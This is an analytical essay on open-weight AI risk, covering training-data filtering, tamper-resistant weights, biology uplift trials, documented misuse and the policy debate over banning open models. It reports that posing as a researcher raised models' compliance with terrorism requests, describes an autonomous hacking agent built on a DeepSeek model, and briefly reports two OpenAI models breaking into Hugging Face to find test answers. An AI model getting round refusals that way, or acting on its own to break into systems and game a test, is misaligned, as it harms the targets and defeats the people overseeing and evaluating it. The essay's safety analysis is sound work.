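Filtering the training data is the most direct way to build a model that lacks an ability. The developer searches the data for material on, say, biological weapons, removes it, and trains the model on the rest.

In 2025, researchers from AISI, the non-profit EleutherAI and other institutions tested how well filtering a model's training data withstands later retraining. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and removed text relevant to biological threats from the data for some of them. These filtered models had far less of the dangerous knowledge and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The team then retrained them as an attacker would. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had often failed within a few dozen steps (small updates to the weights). The filtered models still showed substantial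 resistance after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

This is the best evidence so far that a published model can keep a safeguard, but 10,000 steps is less protection than it sounds. Using the earlier approximation for training costs, processing 300 million tokens with a model of that size takes about nine hours on one H100 and costs around 24 dollars. For a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3, the figure is roughly 360 dollars, though real costs would be higher. An attacker would find it harder to collect the text, which is about as long as 2,500 books, and to recognise which of it is accurate. The experiment therefore suggests that the safeguard would hinder groups that lack expertise more than those that lack money.

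The filtered models could also use dangerous information provided at the time of use, for example through a search tool, because filtering removes facts from the weights but leaves the ability to read and reason. A model in an ordinary agent framework can look things up, so filtering helps most with knowledge that is hard to find online or that a user wouldn't know to search for.

No one has shown that the result holds for the largest models, either. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Larger models generally learn more from a few examples, so the documents that a filter misses may matter more, and a large model may be able to use ordinary science to work out some of what the filter removed. *The Open-Weight Problem* calls such methods promising but early, and notes that researchers have tested them only at relatively small scales.

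OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only some of the biology data from training achieves little. When training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous text and also cut the amount of several biology datasets by about half. Judging by a comparison with o4-mini, which had the full amount, the model still did as well on biological tests as its general ability would predict. OpenAI took this as some reassurance that an attacker might not gain much by putting the data back.

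### Published models of biology

Leaving dangerous data out of training may be a less durable safeguard for models that work with DNA than for models that work with ordinary language. The Arc Institute in California published Evo 2 in 2025 after training it on the genomes of a vast range of organisms. The developers left out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, so the model predicted those viruses' sequences poorly.

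Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether this would hold. They retrained a 7-billion-parameter version on public virus data, holding back some viruses to test whether its learning carried over to them. The costs below again assume $2.74 an hour for an H100, and those in the two middle rows are scaled up from the times the researchers reported for shorter training.

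| What they tested | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a virus closely related to those in the new data | $2 | As good as on harmless DNA |
| Predicting more distant relatives, first virus family | $40 | Error measure about 20% lower, still worse than on harmless DNA |
| Predicting more distant relatives, second family | $79 | No significant improvement |
| Predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses | $79 | Correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 |

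For the last task, the researchers didn't need to retrain the model. A simple calculation on its internal activity gave a correlation of 0.159, close to that of a protein model whose developers hadn't excluded any viruses. The model had apparently learned something about viruses in general from the other organisms in its training data.

These results are a serious problem for anyone relying on exclusion alone, because the excluded data are in public databases and retraining the model on them cost less than a restaurant meal for closely related viruses. The results are weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. A correlation of 0.16 means its predictions are only slightly better than guesses, and Wei and colleagues say Evo 2's present abilities are not readily exploitable for harm. They tested only one model, and their data on how deadly a virus is came entirely from influenza in mice. The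 two middle rows also show that retraining doesn't recover everything cheaply, at least when the new data cover only distant relatives.

Wei and colleagues consider excluding data from training a more robust safeguard for language models than those added afterward. One possible reason for the difference is that biological sequences are already in the form an Evo model needs, while text about making weapons is scattered, often wrong and mixed with other subjects.

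### Why cyber skill is harder to leave out

Text about biological weapons is a small part of what people write, and a chatbot can do without it. Offensive cyber skill is harder to separate from ordinary programming. A programmer who fixes a flaw must understand how it could make the program misbehave, which is also most of what an attacker wants to know. A developer can remove exploit-writing exercises and accounts of attacks from the training data, but removing programming as well would ruin the product.

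The gpt-oss experiment supports the same conclusion. Training on security puzzles hardly helped because the model lacked persistence, planning and skill with tools. Developers are trying to improve these abilities for ordinary work. As models get better at long programming tasks, they will probably get better at breaking into computers too, even if nobody trains them for it.

Two Chinese developers approached this problem differently in 2026. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, then held back its weights for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company used systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also reserved its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously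 given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

Publishing the weights could pass on only one of Z.ai's safeguards, the model's training to reject malicious tasks, because the others work on Z.ai's own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits.

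Outside tests after the release suggest that the safety work removed little of the model's ability. In Anthropic's tests, the published GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The delay was probably more useful than the safeguards, because it gave Z.ai's security partners time with the model before everyone else had it. But the delay lasted only two weeks, about a tenth of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3.

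Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. It removed cyber-related data from the model's initial training text and from the exercises used in later training, but kept general coding data. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

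If the score is the share of tasks solved, the measures doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Moonshot deserves credit for giving up performance it could have advertised. But the model still did better than its predecessor, so general progress added more ability than the measures removed.

Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how easily somebody could restore the skill. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on puzzles from public competitions, and anyone could retrain K3.1 Pro on similar material. That training improved gpt-oss only a little, but the result may not carry over to K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot removed cyber material from its model, which OpenAI had not done, and K3.1 Pro is much better at programming. Z.ai's success with practice in controlled environments suggests that a skilled team could recover a good part of the missing 9.5 points. An outside test that retrained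 the published weights before measuring the skill would answer the question better than any score for the model as released.

### Training weights to resist change

A developer can also remove the ability after training, or try to make the weights hard to retrain.

Anthropic and the American software company AE Studio have worked on modular training, which steers what a model learns from dangerous material into a separate part of the weights. The developer can delete that part before publishing the rest and keep the complete model for vetted users. A company could then sell a strong biology model to laboratories and publish a safer one without paying for two training runs. Modular training may also work better when filters miss some dangerous documents, because what the model learns from them can still end up mainly in the separate part.

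In a 2025 experiment involving Anthropic researchers, Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues used a method of this kind to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as after a common method of making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. The number of steps may still be small, however, and removing all of biology is simpler than removing only the dangerous parts. The published model would also share the main weakness of a filtered one, since anyone with the right data could teach it the subject again.

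Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent this. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights to make that retraining less effective. Researchers usually measure success by how many retraining steps it takes to restore the dangerous ability. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, ordinary refusals fail in a few steps, while TAR, one of the best-known tamper-resistant methods, withstands hundreds. These figures depend on which attacks the testers try. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that modest changes to the retraining could defeat TAR and another method.

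*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a way to lock the weights of DNA models so that retraining is less effective at recovering knowledge of viruses, without changing how the models behave for other users. Retraining may still recover some of that knowledge, and the review recommends combining several safeguards because no single one is sufficient.

Guerra would like developers to build tamper-resistant safeguards but thinks it is unclear whether they ever will. This is difficult because a developer has to choose its defence before release, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. AI agents are also becoming good at the engineering needed to modify a model. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that an attacker with a capable enough agent will no longer need much expertise, so a safeguard can only raise the cost of an attack.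 Thousands of extra retraining steps on a small model currently cost less than 100 dollars.

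## How much has AI helped people who try to cause harm, in trials and in real attacks?

A model helps an attacker only if they do better with it than with a search engine and a textbook. Researchers call this improvement uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research relies too much on fixed tests of models and should measure how much more harm people could do with AI than without it. In biology, this ideally means testing people in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive. Until 2026, most public trials of hands-on work were very small or very short.

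### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory, attempting five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a common research tool that isn't known to cause disease.

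The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI access blocked. Everyone worked alone, with a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without their usual outer filters, so the AI group's position was much like that of someone using a published model of similar quality.

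The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the AI group did slightly worse, with a success rate 0.79 times that of the internet group. But with only nine successes, this estimate is very uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 17 per cent, so the results are compatible with AI either lowering a novice's chances of success or more than doubling them.

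Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. A separate panel of experts and superforecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them.

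Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step in all but one case. Pooling all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Overall, the results suggest that the AI of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, and very probably did not triple their chances at a typical task.

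If the chance of success rose 1.4-fold at each of four independent steps, success at all four would be nearly four times as likely. This trial shows no sign of such an effect. The same statistical model estimated only a 1.3-fold gain for completing the three central tasks together, though with a wide range of 0.69 to 2.35.

Five people completed the central tasks in eight weeks of half-days without AI. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, which specialists had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Tacit knowledge was therefore less of an obstacle in that task than many had assumed, at least for people with a working laboratory.

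### Why AI helps more on paper

Studies of written and computer-based work have given mixed results, and the latest shows a much larger effect. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial with newer models, in which novices spent up to 13 hours on a problem. Those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

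The computer-based and laboratory results differ partly because a novice can pass a computer-based test by copying a correct answer from a model, whereas in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the answer by hand, over days, and notice when something is going wrong. Hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them than by reading a description, and participants in both groups of Hong's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

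Novices also have trouble judging what a model tells them. When participants in the laboratory trial asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often. An expert would have caught some of these mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why AI can speed up trained researchers but help beginners much less. OpenAI's trial is at least consistent with this, since the experts gained more than the students.

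A third possibility is that the participants used the models badly. Two fifths of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Somewhat more skilful users, or an agent that asks users for photographs, might therefore get much more help from the same model. However, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

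### What an old null result shows about newer models

For most of the trial, the best models available to participants dated from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only after about six weeks. If open-weight models have stayed within fourteen months of closed ones, the longest lag Epoch AI has recorded, they matched all of these models by about October 2026. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence of what an open-weight model of modest quality can do for a beginner now.

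The trial by Hong and colleagues is poor evidence about the best models of late 2026. They point out that newer biology tools make fewer errors in analysing sequences, which were one of the main problems with the models they tested, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. However, there is also too little evidence to claim that today's models give novices a large advantage in the laboratory, because in 2025 better scores on written tests did not translate into comparable gains in laboratory work.

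The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had free equipment and materials, legal permission and pay, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. A group planning mass murder would have to arrange all of this itself without attracting attention. But the group could also work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings, ask people for advice and recruit someone who already had the skills, all of which the trial ruled out. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would reduce the uncertainty more than another written test would.

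### A hacker in Zhuhai

An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory, so we would expect AI to make a difference there sooner. The most detailed public account of an attacker using a Chinese open-weight model comes from Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes a Chinese-speaking hacker in the city of Zhuhai, apparently working alone, who connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free agent framework, and sent the agent orders through Telegram.

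Unit 42 recovered the log of one session, from 7 May 2026. The agent first looked for organisations running a program with a recently published flaw. It found 84 installations and tried to break in, but the few that seemed promising were not set up in a way that allowed the attack. The agent gave up on that program and compared ten families of products by how many installations were visible online and how serious their known flaws were. It settled on a program for automating office work with about 25,000 installations in China, took a sample of roughly 100 and checked about 40 of them. Three ran vulnerable versions. The attack needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and the agent found none.

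Unit 42 found no further instructions from the hacker after the initial task. It estimates that the agent took minutes to select targets, a job that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. But none of the autonomous attacks in the recovered records succeeded. Using ordinary manual methods, the hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers belonging to others. Altogether, the hacker and the agent tried to attack more than 460 targets. The known success rate is therefore about 3 per cent, but the hacker deleted one list of further targets before Unit 42 could read it.

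Unit 42 thinks the agent only narrowly failed, because less carefully configured targets would have been vulnerable to the same attacks. That is plausible, but Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in emphasising the threat. The hacker described themselves as a security researcher and ran an automated news service about software flaws, so the case shows a competent person working faster with AI. It provides no evidence that AI gave new abilities to someone who lacked skill.

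The campaign also depended less on open publication than it seems. The hacker used DeepSeek's own service rather than a private copy of its model, so the company could in principle have noticed the attacks and closed the account. The hacker had also configured Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through an intermediary that made their use harder to trace. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and the company had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 contacted it. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek's more permissive model. If DeepSeek had closed the account too, the hacker could still have run the model from its published weights.

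Some months earlier, hackers had achieved more with a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. It said the model had done most of the work. The group had more resources than one person in Zhuhai, so the two cases are not a fair comparison of the models, but the Claude attack shows that a company running a closed model can fail to notice a serious attack in time to prevent it.

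### States, criminals and abuse imagery

State-linked groups in China have also started using models whose weights are public. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, such groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop advanced malware. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group was using, but it said DeepSeek's models were popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and are easy to customise.

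The increase may have other causes, such as new government orders or more staff, and a security firm may have become better at recognising these groups' attacks. These are experienced hackers with state support, so even if AI explains the whole increase, it is evidence that AI lets capable attackers do more. It does not show that a small group can now do what only a state could before.

People have already used published image models to do harm on a large scale, and much of that harm has come from individuals with no such support. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and has them removed, examined one hidden forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a single month. It assessed some of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) calls open-source models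 the perpetrators' "tool of choice" because they run offline on the user's own device, where there is little opportunity for moderation.

This is the clearest example of publication giving many people a harmful ability. Many wanted it, a home computer was enough to run the model, and nobody could withdraw the software once the abuse became known. The case differs from mass killing in two ways. The image is itself the harmful product, so the offender needs no further skill or materials, and far more people want such images than want to kill millions. The case is therefore strong evidence that some people will misuse a published model that supplies everything they need, but weak evidence about attacks in which the model supplies only a part.

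The number of models that don't refuse harmful requests has also been growing. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, counted about 7,000 on the platform Hugging Face in November 2025, and in October 2026 he gave a figure of 15,000 in the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). These figures indicate how easy such models are to find, but not how many people misuse them, since many users presumably want uncensored fiction or frank answers.

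### Most known cases involve closed models

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that criminals have used closed models in most of the documented cases so far. Its examples are all from 2026. In one, criminals were preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown flaw, using an exploit that Google was highly confident AI had helped to develop. In another, Anthropic reported growing use of its models to write malicious software and steal passwords. In a third, OpenAI disrupted a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams.

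Anthropic's 2026 disclosure is the most relevant to mass casualties. The five researchers whose accounts the company closed were doing biological work that could have aided weapons development. Much legitimate work on diseases also fits that description, and public accounts of the cases don't establish that any of the five intended harm. But the laboratory trial suggests that a model's advice would probably help people with training the most. If the five had used a private copy of a published model, no company would have seen the work.

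Terrorists have also used AI, at first mainly for propaganda. DW reports a notable rise in 2025 in incidents where extremists used it to plan, research and prepare attacks, including cases in the United States, Israel, Finland and France. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram in 2025 and early 2026. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make its bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and learn how to arm drones.

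These interviews are valuable because they don't rely on what a company noticed, and they still seem to show that the group mainly used the best-known commercial systems. But former members may exaggerate or misremember, and nobody can easily check how much worse the bombs would have been without AI. Boko Haram is also a large armed organisation with years of experience in making weapons.

Closed services have given dangerous advice in official tests too. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that its investigators had got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. The plans covered bombings in American cities and strikes on the power grid. Even if a plan looked viable to investigators, an attacker would still have to take several more steps, such as obtaining explosives and avoiding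 arrest. But the result suggests that someone who wants AI's help with an attack may not need an open-weight model.

### Why few known cases prove little

RUSI based its judgement largely on reports by companies that run closed models and can search their own records of use. The developer of a published model has no such records for private copies and, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, cannot trace a particular misuse to its source.

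Uneven detection can greatly distort the public record. Suppose closed services and private copies each had 100 cases of serious misuse, but 50 of the closed cases came to light and only five of the private ones. Someone reading the public record would think closed models were ten times as dangerous, although the real numbers were equal. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones.

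The same problem affects the meaning of silence. If the expected number of real cases is λ, and each has an independent probability d of becoming known, the chance that the public hears of none is approximately

P(no known cases) = exp(−λd).

| Expected real cases (λ) | If half become known | If one in twenty becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 0.7% |

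An absence of reports is weak evidence that people rarely misuse private copies of AI models. If ten people had misused private copies, the most likely outcome is that we would hear of no cases, though that would be very surprising if they had used a closed service instead. If there were hundreds of cases of private misuse, complete silence would be hard to explain.

Even so, attackers may in fact use closed models more often. Closed models are usually more capable, need no special hardware and have far more users. The hacker in Zhuhai considered several models and chose to use a service rather than run a private copy. Attackers also make mistakes, and without one, Unit 42 would have learned much less about this hacker. Following an order sent through Telegram, Hermes Agent put the hacker's whole home directory on the internet, including passwords for AI services, lists of targets and a record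 of the attacks.

Police can find a private model when they seize a suspect's computer, but this takes time. The Combating Terrorism Center warns that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years earlier, and include only the cases that led to a charge. Its article reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, has counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. That figure counts deaths in the attacks, so it doesn't show how many people would have lived if the attackers had had no AI.

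### Has a published model led to a mass-casualty attack?

As of early December 2026, no mass-casualty attack has been publicly traced to a published model. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that no major AI-enabled biological or chemical incident had happened, but he cited an attack in India in which people had consulted models about making poisons such as ricin. Homeland Security Newswire describes terrorist uses of AI, mostly involving closed systems, and judges that they have not reached the catastrophic level that AI experts and security officials warn about.

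The difficulty of observing misuse matters less here than for espionage or fraud, because an attack that kills hundreds of people cannot stay secret, and governments would investigate it for years. Investigators might still fail to learn that the attackers had used a privately run model, especially if the attackers died and destroyed their computers. An attempt that failed early would leave very little evidence. The record is therefore good evidence that no small group has used a published model to cause an enormous disaster, but we can't reliably infer from it how many have tried.

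Some people expect smaller attacks to give warning before a catastrophic one. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that AI would make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective. At the first stage, a campaign of anthrax letters might kill two people instead of one, and governments would react strongly as soon as that happened. The essay acknowledges that biological attacks may be too rare to provide this warning. If AI improved fast enough, there might be no attempt between the two stages.

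The seriousness of this objection depends on how often people attempt attacks. If somebody attempted a biological attack once every five years on average, and AI took two years to go from the first stage to the second, the chance of at least one attempt in between would be about 33 per cent. With one attempt a year, it would be 86 per cent. These rates are also invented. Governments can treat an attempt as a warning about AI only if investigators discover that AI played a part. According to the essay, there is a real risk that no warning will come, but a warning is more likely.

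### How to get better evidence

Researchers can work around the lack of records by testing how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. In a pilot benchmark described by the Combating Terrorism Center, Tech Against Terrorism put such requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Around a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary search would turn up.

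The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they warned the user that the request was dangerous but still answered it. When the testers presented themselves as researchers instead of stating a wish to cause harm, the share of requests fulfilled rose from 17 to 42 per cent, although the technical content was the same. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but helped with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection or using autonomous systems.

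Among models with their safeguards in place, whether the weights were public did not predict behaviour very well. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, followed closely by MiniMax. But the two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed fulfilled 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

The pilot was in some respects an easy test for the models, because each request was a single question with no follow-up or attempt to get round a refusal. Real users can persist, so the Combating Terrorism Center treats the results as a lower bound on how much models will help. That bound doesn't extend to what people can do with the help, because the benchmark grades only the text that a model produces, and the laboratory trial showed that good text can be far from enough for a successful experiment.

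Its most useful feature is the comparison with web search. The testers had an agent search the web for what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, then graded how much the model's answer added. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond that public information. One such answer doesn't show that a model is reliably helpful, but the method measures something close to marginal risk. If other organisations repeated it with new models, longer conversations and outside graders, the results could show whether the advantage over ordinary searching is growing. Trials with people, like those Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, would still be needed to measure how much of that advantage users can act on.

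Predictions made in advance can also help. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means may happen. A pre-mortem imagines that something has already gone wrong and asks what led to it. The paper counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion, a threshold taken from existing AI laws. A global catastrophe would involve 16 million times as many deaths as the 50 in this definition, so even a correct forecast of the first major event would be limited evidence about the largest ones.

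In the interview, Casper predicted that a very large incident would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks developers who use every available protection can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse. An attack using a well-protected closed model would be evidence against his prediction. An attack using either of the other two kinds would support it, but would not show which of them is more dangerous. The official test in which all four leading chatbots helped to plan attacks suggests that people may disagree about which closed models are well protected.

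Casper also expected that an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, which outside testers can check without waiting for an attack. Predictions about the attack itself are harder to check. After an attack, investigators would need to establish which model the attackers had used, whether someone had altered it, and whether it had done anything for them that a search engine could not. They could ask the developer of a closed service for its records, but if the attackers had used a private copy, investigators would probably need the attackers' own computers.

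## Would keeping powerful models unpublished make catastrophe less likely?

Even if a small group killed thousands of people with the help of a published model, keeping the model unpublished would have been better only if the group could not have used a closed service or another developer's model instead, and if losing the model would not have hurt defenders more than attackers. American companies argued over these points in July 2026, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models.

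### The case for openness

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, now has more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that many outside teams can find weaknesses in a published model, whereas a closed one can fail in ways that outsiders never see.

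Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software that people use with open models, so they have an interest in the outcome. They also don't all agree. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art.

The signatories also worry about concentrated power. If a few companies control all the strongest models, a failure at one of them affects everybody who depends on it. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear in 2015. The order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, shows that this fear is plausible. A government or company with sole control of the most powerful AI might do more harm than any terrorist group. Nobody has found a way to measure these two dangers on a common scale, so a reasonable person can accept that publication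 helps some attackers and still favour it. But publication spreads power less than it seems to, since only organisations with a lot of hardware can run the largest models at scale.

The best example of the defensive argument for open models is an attack on Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected login details and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days, without sending any of the stolen login details in the log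 outside the company.

*China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face to find answers to a test of their hacking ability. Keeping the models' weights secret did not prevent the break-in.

This is strong evidence that a defender may need a model that no other company controls, but weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous models. GLM-5.2 could read the logs well, yet it had failed every task on Anthropic's harder exploit test, so this defensive work needed much less ability than a serious attack. Closed developers could also approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, though the teams would still have to send their logs to another company. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards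 on hosted models.

Defenders can also benefit from a model before its developer publishes it. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it opened a register of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also offered to scan code for open-source maintainers, Axios reports. Z.ai did both about two weeks before it released GLM-5.3's weights.

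### How much does one more release add?

A release does little harm if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a test of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already make possible. The test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
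2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They said none of the six showed by itself that open models had made society less safe, though they did not call the studies wrong. They then assessed two threats themselves. They judged the added risk low for the automated search for software flaws, partly because attackers had used such tools for years and partly because the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since many image models ran on an ordinary laptop or even a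 phone.

The first judgement was reasonable in February 2024 but is now out of date, because GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance, so readers can see which part of the analysis needs revising. They also warned that their test cannot settle whether to release a model, since it does not weigh the risks against the benefits or cover unforeseen threats.

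Choosing what to compare a release with is harder. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its researchers warned that many small steps can add up to a dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparing each open release with the previous one as a "slippery slope".

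Suppose each release raises an attacker's chance of success by 20 per cent over the previous release, and every developer finds that increase acceptable. After ten releases the chance is about six times what it was at the start (1.2¹⁰), and after twenty it is about 38 times.

A fixed baseline would make this growth visible. OpenAI uses one when it measures biological capability against the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline can also overstate the benefit of withholding a model. Once an equally capable model is public, withholding another protects hardly anybody and still deprives people of its benefits. So someone deciding on a single release needs to know what that release will add, while a government making rules for all developers needs to know how far the total has risen.

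The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, recommends that developers regularly review the cumulative trend. It also recommends the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models, and only light measures for releases well below them. This second recommendation is risky because, if the best closed models are already far past the point of danger, a model that trails them by a year may be past it too.

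### The case for restraint

Dario Amodei answered the letter within days in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control over their own systems. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where defence is slow. He wanted to settle the question by testing models before release.

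Amodei also explained that the ban then under discussion would not help, because it would have stopped American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, and people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He deserves credit for opposing the ban, since Anthropic would gain from restrictions on its open competitors.

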